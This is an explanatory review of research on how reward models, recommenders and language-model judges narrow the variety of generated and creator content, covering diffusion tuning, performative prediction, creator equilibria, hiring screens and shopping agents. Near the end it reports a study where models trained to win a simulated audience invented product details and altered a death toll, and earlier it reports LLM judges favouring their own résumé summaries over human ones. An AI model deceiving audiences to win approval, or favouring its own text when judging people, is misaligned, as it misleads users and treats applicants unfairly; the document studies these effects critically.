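Even a good aesthetic scorer can reduce the variety of a generator's output, for the same reasons that apply to language models. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) shows six SDXL pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, before and after the model was trained on PickScore. The later pictures score higher but lack the earlier ones' variety of poses and backgrounds.

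A KL penalty can limit this loss. The exact divergence is hard to calculate for these generators, which remove noise in many steps, so Jena and colleagues penalised the difference between the trained and original generators' predictions at each step.

The right size for the penalty is hard to find. SDXL made good pictures with a penalty of 10, but the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each value needs its own training run, which took 32 hours of computing time on an H100 chip, so trying ten values would take 320 hours for one generator and one scorer.

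Jena and colleagues propose Annealed Importance Guidance, which needs only one trained generator. They found that the early steps of generation settle the broad content of a picture and the later ones add fine detail. Their method therefore starts with the original generator and gradually shifts to the trained one. The user can set the balance for each picture without retraining. In a user study, the method produced more varied pictures than the trained generator alone, and people rated their quality higher.

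This can restore variety in poses and backgrounds, but it would probably do less to remove a scorer's preferences for colour, texture and finish, because the trained generator still handles the final steps.

### Personal scores

Users of Midjourney often describe a "Midjourney look", with dramatic light, rich colour and a polished finish. Testing this would require comparing Midjourney's pictures with those of other generators on the same prompts. Users can move away from the default style with Midjourney's personalisation feature. They choose between pairs of pictures, and the service uses their choices to build a profile that steers the pictures it makes for them.

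Suppose half of all users like a brightness of 2 out of 10, the other half like 8, and their dislike of a picture grows with the square of its distance from their favourite. The average dislike is 18 at a brightness of 2 or 8, but only 9 at a brightness of 5. A scorer fitted to the average would favour 5, which is nobody's favourite. With personal scores, each group would get the brightness it likes.

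Personalisation may make different users' pictures less alike while narrowing what each user sees. If someone picks dark pictures a few times and the service then shows mostly dark ones, their later choices will provide little evidence of whether they like bright ones. A profile also describes only usual taste, so a user who normally likes polished portraits still needs the generator to follow a request for an ugly one.

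People's tastes may also adapt to the pictures they are shown. In a conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that people who see polished pictures come to expect polish, and that the next generator then learns this expectation from new preference data. They have not measured this loop. Testing it would require following people's choices over time and comparing those who see mostly polished pictures with those who see a wider range. If the effect is real, it would also affect personal profiles, because these are built from the choices of people who have already spent time with the generator's default style.

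## Creators who make content for recommendation systems

A typical reward model gives an answer the same score for every reader, but a recommendation system can score the same video highly for one person and poorly for another. Creators who want more views may therefore all aim for the largest audience or spread out over smaller ones. Several groups of researchers have used game theory to work out when each happens, drawing on the older ideas of strategic classification and performative prediction.

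### Changing the features a classifier measures

*Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt and colleagues, describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The Contestant then changes those features to get accepted, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The Jury wants its decisions to match the results of applying a true rule to the original features, so it has to allow for the Contestant's response when it chooses its own rule.

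*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has an example in which everyone with a true score of 50 or more deserves acceptance. Suppose that people can add up to 2 points to their score and find acceptance worth the effort. If the Jury publishes a cut-off of 50, people with scores of 48 and 49 get in. If it publishes 52, everyone who deserves acceptance can reach the cut-off and nobody else can, so every decision is correct. But people with scores of 50 and 51 have to raise their scores to get in, even though they already deserve acceptance.

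The higher cut-off also makes people more alike. Those who started at 50, 51 and 52 all end up with a score of 52.

A rule that accounts for gaming is often hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is computationally hard, though they can get close to it for some natural kinds of cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a locally optimal rule is also hard.

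In this game, one person's acceptance takes nothing away from anyone else, whereas creators have to compete because someone watching one video isn't watching another.

### Models that change their own training data

The Jury publishes its rule once, but a platform keeps retraining its model on behaviour that the previous model influenced. Perdomo and colleagues set out this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and it came up earlier in connection with repeated rounds of RLHF. Let D(θ) be the data that arise after a platform starts using model θ. Retraining then chooses

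next model = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ)

where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged.

Suppose a platform estimates the average length of the videos people finish, and favours videos near that length. Creators adjust, and the next average is 6 minutes plus 0.4 times the platform's last estimate. Starting from 5 minutes, the estimates rise to 8, 9.2 and 9.7, and settle at 10. If creators respond three times as strongly, so that 0.4 becomes 1.2, the estimates go from 5 to 12, 20.4 and 30.5 and keep growing.

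The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a general guarantee that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/L. Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the least the loss curves upwards, and L is the fastest its slope can change. For squared error, γ/L is 1, so a response of 0.4 meets this condition and one of 1.2 does not. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss generally does not curve upwards everywhere.

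According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a platform can still reach approximate stability without meeting this condition if it updates its model with a suitable online-learning method and then chooses at random among the successive versions. This works no matter how the data change in response to the model.

A stable model can still be a bad one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. Something similar could happen to a new genre. Suppose a platform promotes the genre with strength θ, between 0 and 1, and creators respond with content of quality z = 0.75θ. The platform's loss is θ²/2 − zθ, so promotion reduces the loss only if the content is good enough. Each retraining treats the current quality as fixed and minimizes the loss by setting θ = z. Starting from full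 promotion, θ falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches zero, where the loss is 0. If the platform had kept promoting the genre at full strength, quality would have stayed at 0.75 and the loss would have been −0.25.

### A model of creators competing for users

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) works out what creators will make if a platform recommends each user the item that suits them best.

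The model represents each user as a vector, a list of non-negative numbers that might record how much the user likes comedy and drama. Each item has a vector of the same kind. The platform predicts an item's value to a user by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. An item with 0.8 for comedy and 0.6 for drama is worth 0.8 to a user with 1 for comedy and 0 for drama. The platform recommends the item with the highest predicted value to each user, and the item's producer earns 1 for each user who receives the recommendation.

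The direction of an item's vector represents its genre, and the length represents its quality. Producing an item costs its vector's length raised to the power b, where b is at least 1. The producer pays this once, no matter how many people the item reaches.

No equilibrium exists in which every producer makes one fixed item. If two items tie for a user, either producer can win that user by improving slightly. If there are no ties, a winning producer can save money by lowering quality slightly. In equilibrium, producers therefore have to choose what they make at random. Jagadeesan and colleagues study equilibria in which all producers draw their items from the same distribution. They define specialisation as this distribution containing more than one genre.

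Whether producers specialise depends on how hard it is to please everyone with one item. Each possible item of length 1 has a list of its values to each user, with each value raised to the power b. If the numbers in some weighted average of several items' lists have a larger product than those in any single item's list, every equilibrium of this kind has several genres. Otherwise, there is an equilibrium with only one. This condition doesn't depend on the number of producers.

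With two equally large groups of users and ordinary geometric length, the condition becomes a threshold for b:

threshold = 2/(1 − s)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the two groups' tastes, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same mix). Producers all make the same genre below the threshold and specialise above it.

| Similarity of tastes | Threshold for b |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
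| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20 |

At b = 20, doubling an item's quality would multiply its cost by about a million, so groups with very similar tastes will nearly always get the same genre.

When there is a single genre, it is the one that maximises the product of all users' values. Falahati and colleagues found the same kind of compromise between two groups in a retraining loop. Production costs also affect the genre. When Jagadeesan and colleagues calculated the shared genre for 943 users of MovieLens, a film-rating website, it leaned towards features that were cheaper to produce.

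### Two users and two producers

Suppose one user likes only comedy and the other only drama, so the threshold for b is 2. An item worth 1 to both users has the vector (1, 1) and a length of √2, so it costs 2^(b/2). Two separate items, each worth 1 to one user, cost 2 in total. At b = 1 the combined item costs 1.41, less than the two separate items. At b = 4 it costs 4, twice as much as the separate items.

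If b is below 2, both producers make an even blend of comedy and drama. Their items differ only in quality, and the better one wins both users. On average each producer earns 1 and spends 1, which leaves no profit.

If b is 4, all items have the same quality and cost 0.5 to make, but their genres vary. Against a rival who follows the equilibrium, an item at angle φ from pure comedy wins the comedy fan with probability cos²φ and the drama fan with probability sin²φ. These probabilities add up to 1, so every mix of the two genres wins one user on average and earns its producer the same profit, 0.5.

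"Specialisation" overstates the result, since half of the items lie within 15 degrees of an even blend and only 13% lie within 15 degrees of pure comedy or pure drama. Blends become rarer as more producers join. With infinitely many producers, there is an equilibrium in which each makes either pure comedy or pure drama.

Producers who specialise compete less directly, so they can spend less of their income on quality. Users may therefore get more variety but lower quality. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether users are better off overall.

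Effort can also fall because the platform learns slowly. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues extend the model to a platform that judges creators by their earlier work. Good work then brings more recommendations only later, and creators care less about later income. Suppose income loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay, b is 2, and the platform's learning rate after t rounds is 1/√t. In the simplest version of the model, the quality of an item is then at most 9/√t, or 0.09 after 10,000 rounds. Hu and colleagues show that a platform can prevent this decline by penalising creators for low-quality content.

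### When the platform spreads exposure

Platforms don't always show people the best match. They also show less certain choices to learn how people react, which researchers call exploration. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, include this in what they call exposure games. Every item has a length of 1, so producers choose only the genre and pay no costs. The probability that a user sees an item is

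exp(value/τ) / sum of exp(value/τ) over all items

The temperature τ determines how widely the platform spreads exposure. When τ is near zero, the best match gets nearly all the exposure, and as τ rises, the shares even out until every item gets a similar amount.

Suppose 70% of users like only comedy, 30% like only drama, and all ten producers make items that match the average user. Each producer gets 10% of the exposure. The table gives the exposure of one producer who switches to pure drama.

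| Temperature | Exposure after switching |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 100 | 9.96% |

At a temperature of 0.1, drama fans see the new item nearly every time. At a temperature of 1, the producer gains some exposure among drama fans but loses more among comedy fans.

Hron and colleagues prove that, at a high enough temperature, no producer can gain more than a little by moving away from the average user. A high temperature gives all items similar exposure, so a small change to an item affects its exposure in proportion to the change in its average value across users.

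But the incentive to conform also weakens as the temperature rises. At a temperature of 100, a producer who switches to drama loses only 0.04 percentage points of exposure. A producer who enjoys making dramas, or who would have to pay to change style, has almost no reason to conform. The prediction that producers will make similar content is therefore most convincing at moderate temperatures, where the average item still has a noticeable advantage.

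To test the theory, Hron and colleagues fitted recommendation models to film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from LastFM. They then let 10 or 100 simulated producers adjust their items. At a temperature of 1, the producers gathered around the average user. At lower temperatures they spread out, though a few sometimes ended up with the same item. The researchers suspect this local clustering occurred because the simulated producers all adjusted at once.

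Exploration creates a problem for platforms because it helps them learn what people like but can also discourage creators from making niche items. It gives those items more exposure when the catalogue is fixed, but the effect can reverse once creators respond.

At very low temperatures, some exposure games have no equilibrium in which every creator sticks to one item, so creators might never stop changing what they make.

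### When producers want engagement

Exposure counts every viewer of an item equally. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) assume that producers also care how much users engage with the item. In their model, a producer's reward from a user is the probability of reaching that user multiplied by the item's value to them.

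In a model by Acharya and colleagues, each producer divides a fixed budget among features such as comedy and drama. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, each producer in equilibrium puts its whole budget into one feature. A better match with a user raises both the probability of reaching that user and the engagement that follows, so expected engagement grows more than proportionally as a producer concentrates its budget.

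Suppose the platform shows items in proportion to their value, and rival items have a total value of 4 to each user. An item worth x earns x²/(x + 4). If the producer spends the whole budget on comedy, a comedy fan gets an item worth 1 and the producer earns 0.20. If the producer splits the budget between comedy and drama, a comedy fan and a drama fan each get an item worth 0.5, and the producer earns only 0.11 from both together.

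Producers can still choose different features. If ten producers serve 70 comedy fans and 30 drama fans, it is an equilibrium for seven to make comedy and three to make drama. Each producer then has the equivalent of 10 fans. A comedy producer who switched to drama would share the 30 drama fans with three others and have the equivalent of only 7.5.

Acharya and colleagues also simulated producers using the exposure formula from Hron and colleagues' model. In a simulation with 100 producers and user vectors from MovieLens, all the producers chose the most popular feature at a temperature of 100. As the temperature fell, their choices varied more and average engagement rose. Both studies therefore find that concentrating exposure on the best matches encourages variety.

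If creators become alike, Hron and colleagues predict that they will make a blend matching the average user, which would be mostly comedy with some drama in the 70/30 example. Acharya and colleagues predict that they will make only comedy. At high temperatures, this difference comes from how the models limit producers, and it would remain if both rewarded engagement. Acharya and colleagues give producers a fixed budget to divide. Each unit put into comedy brings more reward than a unit put into drama, so producers put everything into comedy. Hron and colleagues instead fix the geometric length of each item, so adding a little drama takes away very little comedy and some blending increases the reward.

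Temperatures can't be compared directly between studies because they depend on how each system scales its predictions. Multiplying all predicted values by ten has the same effect on exposure as dividing the temperature by ten. Specialisation began at a temperature of around 10 in Acharya and colleagues' MovieLens simulation, but the producers in Hron and colleagues' study still clustered together at 1.

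### Which assumptions produce sameness

The table combines the results of the three models.

| Condition | Creators become more alike if | Creators become more varied if |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes | Users want similar things | Users want very different things |
| Production costs | One item can please several groups cheaply | Separate items are cheaper |
| Exposure | The platform spreads it widely | The best match gets most of it |
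| Description of users | The system uses few features | The system uses many features |

The last row comes from Jagadeesan and colleagues' work with MovieLens. When they described users with more features, the estimated threshold for specialisation generally fell, because the users looked less alike. A platform can therefore influence the variety of content by changing how many features it uses to describe users, even though that choice seems unrelated to creators.

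Personalisation makes variety possible in all three models. If a platform used one set of tastes for everyone, producers in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model would all choose the same genre and compete only on quality. Language models trained against the same reward model are in a similar position.

The models also assume that creators know how the platform will score an item before they make it. Real creators often copy successful rivals instead, which could make them more alike than the models predict. The models further assume that all creators have the same production costs. Differences in these costs would make creators less alike than predicted, because someone who is good at comedy and bad at drama has a reason to specialise even if the platform gives them no incentive to.

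### Retraining that rewards variety

Platforms often make their recommendations more varied by re-ranking the highest-scoring items, moving down those that are too similar to others in the list. This changes what users see, but creators still have a reason to make whatever scores highest. In *Performative Recommendation*, Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023) propose training the system to encourage creators to make different things from one another.

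Their method repeats a simple cycle. The platform learns a vector for each user, creators change their items to score better, and the platform retrains on the changed items. Each creator moves an item towards the average vector v of the users who might receive it. If x is the old item and α is the cost of change, the new item points in the direction of

v + 2αx

The old item has one-fifth the weight of the users' average at α = 0.1 and four times its weight at α = 2.

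Training normally chooses the user vectors that rank items most accurately. Eilat and Rosenfeld add a reward for variety in each user's recommendations, but calculate it from the items that creators are likely to make next. The platform can then adjust its user vectors to give creators reasons to change their items in different ways.

This works only if items have different potential audiences. If two items have the same potential users and creators can change their items without penalty, both creators move to the same point, whatever the platform does. In theory, one different user for each item can be enough for maximum variety, provided that the platform gives no weight to accuracy. In practice, the audiences probably have to differ more.

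Eilat and Rosenfeld tested the method on Yelp reviews of 1,520 restaurants by 236 users. They simulated ten rounds in which restaurants changed their features and the platform retrained its model. The table gives the results for α = 0.1. Diversity is the average difference between the restaurants in a user's top ten, and an accuracy of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Training method | Target accuracy | Diversity over time |
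|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | None | Fell by about 40% |
| Accuracy only, then re-ranking | None | Slightly better |
| Reward for variety among current items | 0.9 | Fell by about 20% |
| Reward for variety among expected items | Same as accuracy only | Stayed level or rose slightly |
| Reward for variety among expected items | 0.9 | Doubled |

When the researchers removed the reward after five rounds, diversity dropped immediately. Their method also had less of an advantage when it was harder for restaurants to change. At α = 2, restaurants changed so little in each round that rewarding variety among current items eventually worked as well, though more slowly.

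When the platform trained only for accuracy, its accuracy came close to 1 as diversity fell. Eilat and Rosenfeld suggest that the restaurants had become so similar that almost any ranking was correct. This would have looked like an improvement to anyone monitoring only accuracy.

The simulation used real reviews, but it generated the restaurants' responses with the same formula that the method uses to predict them. It therefore shows how much a platform could gain if it predicted creators' behaviour well. Real restaurants also can't change their cuisine or location as easily as the formula allows.

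### What creators have changed in practice

Creators have adapted to platforms in several well-known cases. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research on musicians who changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. Hron and colleagues cite press reports about a 2018 change to Facebook's main feed. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned that the new feed promoted junk and divisive content, and political messaging in Poland reportedly became more negative.

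These examples are at most evidence that creators adapted, and the cause remains uncertain. Spotify's payment rules could have changed songs even if its recommendations had stayed the same. Peretti's warning was about what Facebook promoted, which can change without publishers making anything different. The Polish example is closer to evidence that people changed what they produced, but a tense political period could also have made the parties' messages more negative. Separating the effect of ranking from that of politics would require a comparison, for example with the same parties' messages on a platform that had not changed its ranking.

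None of this shows that creators became more alike. Songs can all get shorter without becoming more similar in length, and negative messages can be about very different things.

Ordinary A/B tests can't easily show how creators will respond to a new algorithm. A platform can show two groups of users different rankings, but a creator's work normally reaches both groups. Creators also often take longer to respond than a test lasts. Hron and colleagues therefore suggest simulating creators before a platform introduces a new algorithm. In their MovieLens simulation, where 71% of users were men, systems that described users in more detail gave producers a stronger incentive to target men. A platform can use such a simulation to spot possible problems, but the predictions depend on assumptions about how creators behave.

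Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) reviewed mathematical models of recommendation systems and their users in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*. They found that most of this work tries to predict or control social effects, and they called for more research on monitoring real interactions.

A platform that introduces a new ranking in some countries before others could provide better evidence of convergence. Researchers could compare creators who mainly serve the early countries with those who mainly serve the later ones, and measure how similar each group's work is before and after the change. They would need to examine everything creators upload, because a new ranking can make recommendations more alike even if the uploads stay as varied. They would also need to follow the same creators throughout, because if makers of unusual videos stopped uploading, the remaining uploads would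 look more alike even though nobody had changed their style.

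## Applicants and sellers who write for language-model judges

A job applicant can write a résumé with the same language model that the employer uses to screen it, and an online seller can write product descriptions with the model behind a customer's AI shopping assistant. A video creator, by contrast, can't make a video with a platform's recommendation system. Applicants and sellers may not need to find out what the model rewards, because if it tends to write the kind of text that it also rates highly, its ordinary output will already score well.

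### Résumés that the judge wrote itself

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a language model prefers its own writing, using 2,245 real résumés from before such models came into common use. They removed the short summary of the candidate from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. The same model then saw only the two summaries and chose the stronger one. Both described the same person, so differences between candidates could not explain the choice.

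The researchers measured self-preference as the gap between how often a judge picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one. A judge that picks its own summary in 91% of pairs and the human one in 9% has a gap of 82 points. Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, with gaps of 26 to 98 points.

A model may also write better summaries than most job seekers, so Xu and colleagues tried to hold the quality of the writing constant. They used a regression to estimate how often a judge would pick its own summary if both had the same length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The gap was still 67 to 82 points for the five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but only 28 for the smaller Mistral-7B. The researchers also paid 18 people to compare 30 pairs of summaries each. Three large models consistently chose their own summaries even when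 the annotators thought the human ones were better.

The lengths matched only roughly. Xu and colleagues told the models to write 32 to 84 words, the range of the middle half of the human summaries. The other half fell outside that range, with extremes of 3 and 1,216 words, and a regression may not fully correct for such outliers. In a second version of the test, the models only polished the human summaries. The preference was generally weaker, but for some models the gap still exceeded 90 points.

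Most of this gap may reflect a preference for any model's writing over a person's, which would produce the same result as self-preference. Comparisons between models help separate the two. GPT-4o preferred its own summaries to those of LLaMA 3.3 by 45 points, but it preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own by 39. After the regression, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over LLaMA's, while the other two models showed little or no preference for their own. When the researchers used the annotators' choices to measure quality, none of the three models significantly favoured itself over another model.

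The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much DeepSeek-V3 would favour a rival's summaries over human ones. DeepSeek-V3 prefers its own summaries to human ones by 72 points, a score difference of 1.82, and to GPT-4o's by 12 points, a difference of 0.24. GPT-4o's summaries should then score 1.58 higher than the human ones, which gives a gap of about 66 points. An applicant would therefore get most of the advantage from any capable model, so applicants have a reason to adopt a machine-written style but much less reason to guess which model each employer uses.

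Xu and colleagues suspect that judges favour their own text because they can recognise it. They cite earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But a model might score familiar wording more highly, as typicality bias would predict, without recognising the text as its own.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested the effect of an author label. He gave four texts he had written to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and changed only the filename, which could name ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. On a scale from 0 to 10, seeing its own family name rather than a rival's raised the judge's average score by 0.05 for Gemini, and lowered it by 0.04 for GPT and 0.10 for Claude. Some effects on single texts were larger. Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 higher under its own name and a book extract 0.56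 lower.

In a second study of 90 model-written texts, Popov did find some self-preference. The wording of a text may therefore give an advantage, even though a label alone gives no consistent one. If so, hiding which tool an applicant used would not remove the advantage.

### From a preference to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how the bias might affect who gets interviewed. Each pool had five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a human summary and once with the judge's own. The judge picked four of the ten résumés. Without bias, two of the four would have the judge's summary on average.

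The researchers report that résumés with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If the 60% is a ratio, these résumés took about 2.5 of the four places. But the paper also uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, and if the 60% is such a gap, they took 3.5.

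This advantage exists only while some applicants write without the model. If everyone used it, the employer would still interview four people, and nobody would gain an advantage. An employer can raise its cut-off when all applicants' scores rise equally, as in the simple example of strategic classification. But when only some applicants use the model, a higher cut-off hurts those who write their own résumés.

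Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, they told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two small models with little self-preference and took a majority vote.

| Judge | Gap before | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Voting narrows the gap, but that doesn't necessarily mean the judgments are better. If the two extra judges chose at random, they would both pick the original judge's own summary a quarter of the time and both pick the human one a quarter of the time, so the original judge would decide only half the cases. This alone would halve the gap, from 82 points to 41. An employer would need to check that the panel also chooses better candidates.

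### When many employers share a judge

Employers can also make the same mistakes when they use the same screening tool, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that employers can make worse hires overall by sharing a tool, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own reviewers.

For example, suppose two employers each fill one post from the same pool, which contains one outstanding candidate, and they choose in random order. The tool identifies her 70% of the time. Each employer's reviewers identify her 50% of the time, independently of the other employer's reviewers. An employer that fails to identify her, by either method, ranks her too low to hire her.

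| Screening method | Chance that either employer hires her | Chance for each employer |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 75% | 37.5% |
| Only one uses the tool | 85% | 52.5% with the tool, 32.5% without |
| Both use the tool | 70% | 35% |

If the first employer's reviewers miss her, the second employer's reviewers may still find her, but if both employers use the same tool, the second repeats the first one's mistake. Each employer still does better with the tool, whatever the other does. Its chance rises from 37.5% to 52.5% if the other uses reviewers, and from 32.5% to 35% if the other uses the tool. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it would have had if both had kept their reviewers.

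The result depends on the tool's accuracy. If it found her 80% of the time, sharing it would beat two independent reviews. Self-preference could lower a tool's accuracy below that point, because a judge that favours machine-written summaries will miss some strong candidates who write their own.

For applicants, shared mistakes can matter even more. If ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified person 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject that person about 6 times in a million. If all ten use the same tool and it always gives them the same verdict, all ten will reject that person 30% of the time.

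Employers who use the same language model may not share every mistake, though, because they write different instructions and connect the model to different software. In one of Popov's side tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same unlabelled exam answer an average score of 3.6 through one service and 5.6 through another set-up. If such differences change candidates' rankings as well as their scores, employers would regain some of the benefit of independent reviews.

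### What shopping agents buy

Shopping agents similarly concentrate the buyers' side of a market. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it. They showed the models eight products in random positions and told them to choose one that would suit a typical person.

In some categories, a few products took most of the sales and some brands sold nothing. The favourites also varied between models. Claude bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25%.

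The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show that people would have spread their purchases more widely. Repeatedly asking for a product that suits a typical person also makes the same answer more likely. Real customers would mention budgets and tastes, and the agents did become more sensitive to price when the researchers told them to prioritise it. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, argue that demand from such agents may be more uniform than human demand because models tend to reproduce average patterns in their training data. They present no new data and note that user profiles and differences between models could restore some variety.

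Allouah and colleagues randomly varied prices, ratings, badges and positions to find out what drives the agents' choices. The table gives their estimates of each factor's effect on a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
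| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three agents favoured the top row of the page, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left column and Claude favoured the middle two. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce these effects.

A model update can suddenly change demand. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Although the products on offer were the same, one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, a different office lamp became the bestseller, and the agent switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. A seller who had tuned a listing to the preview would have had to tune it again for the new release.

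### Rewriting a product title

Sellers can change a listing's wording more easily than its ratings. Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category and gave GPT-4.1 the product's features, a screenshot of the shop, and how often the shopping agent had bought each product there. They asked the model to write a more appealing title without inventing features, then repeated the same 200 shopping trials with the new title.

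The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. These averages come from a few large gains, since three-quarters of the combinations of product category and buyer showed no significant change. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover.

GPT-4.1 wrote all the new titles and, when acting as the buyer, also gave them the largest average gain, which is consistent with self-preference. But its lead over Gemini was well within the margin of error, so this is weak evidence that it favors its own writing.

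For one desk mat, GPT-4.1 added the word "large" to the title and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front, citing the pattern of the best-selling competitors. The mat's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, 5.3 with Claude and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini.

The agent's purchases could plausibly make sellers' texts more alike, because they determine which titles look successful and other sellers copy those titles. But only one seller rewrote its title in each test. Suppose eight products have equal shares of 12.5%, and a new title multiplies a product's odds by 1.5. If one seller rewrites, its share rises to 17.6%. If all eight rewrite, each share returns to 12.5%, but the titles may now follow the same pattern.

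### Web pages written for answer engines

Answer engines such as ChatGPT and Gemini combine information from several web pages and cite them. Site owners who want citations edit their pages to suit these engines, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Earlier research found that adding sources and statistics made pages more visible in answers, while repeating keywords, an old search-engine trick, often didn't help or made them less visible.

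In *From Experience to Skill*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026) automated the process with a system called MAGEO. It builds a profile of what each engine tends to favour, such as a particular format or a high density of statistics. One language model plans changes to a page, a second writes several versions, and a third rejects any that distort the original and predicts which of the rest will do best. MAGEO saves the kinds of edits that worked for each engine and type of question and reuses them on other pages.

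To test an edit, Wu and colleagues give an engine the same list of pages twice, with one page edited the second time. Keeping the list fixed prevents changes in search results from affecting the comparison. They score each answer by

0.5 × visibility + 0.5 × influence − 0.5 × (1 − citation accuracy)

Visibility measures how prominently the answer cites the page, and influence measures how much of the page's content the answer conveys faithfully. If influence stays the same, a 0.2 loss in citation accuracy cancels a 0.2 gain in visibility. Wu and colleagues report that MAGEO substantially outperformed nine simpler strategies, such as adding quotations, in tests with GPT-5.2, Gemini-3 Pro and Qwen-3 Max. Language models supplied part of the score, so some of the improvement may reflect those models' preferences.

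Saved editing rules could make websites more alike, because every page edited for the same engine and type of question would follow the same rules. Rules for different engines could make pages differ more, but most site owners publish one version for all engines. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, because only one page in each list is edited.

### Training models to win over an audience

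The sellers and site owners in these experiments changed their texts but not the model that wrote them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on an audience's choices. The three tasks were selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about news on social media.

For each product, candidate or news article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both messages and each picked one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority chose. This is one round of the selection loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, with two messages to choose from. In the other method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments.

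El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about new products, candidates and articles. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
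| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training runs of Llama. Sales rose 6.3% in the run with 5.7% more misrepresentation and 5.9% in the run with 14.0% more. The "sales" are choices by the simulated audience, and a gain of 5.9% means that the trained model's message won 55.9% of contests against the original model's.

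The 14.0% increase is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about three more in a thousand. When GPT-4o checked the original model's pitches three times, its results ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so the rise could easily be noise. In one such claim, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product information didn't say. The original model's pitch didn't mention the material.

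The evidence is stronger for Qwen's social media posts. The trained model won 57.5% of contests, a gain of 7.5 points, and disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, an increase of 188.6%. All three checks gave similar results. In one post, the model changed a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. Llama also became more popular on social media, even though its disinformation fell.

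### What a simulated audience leaves out

The simulated customers saw only the two messages, so they couldn't check whether the case was silicone. Real customers can read reviews or return the product. El and Zou acknowledge that people might penalise invented facts, which would make inventing them less rewarding.

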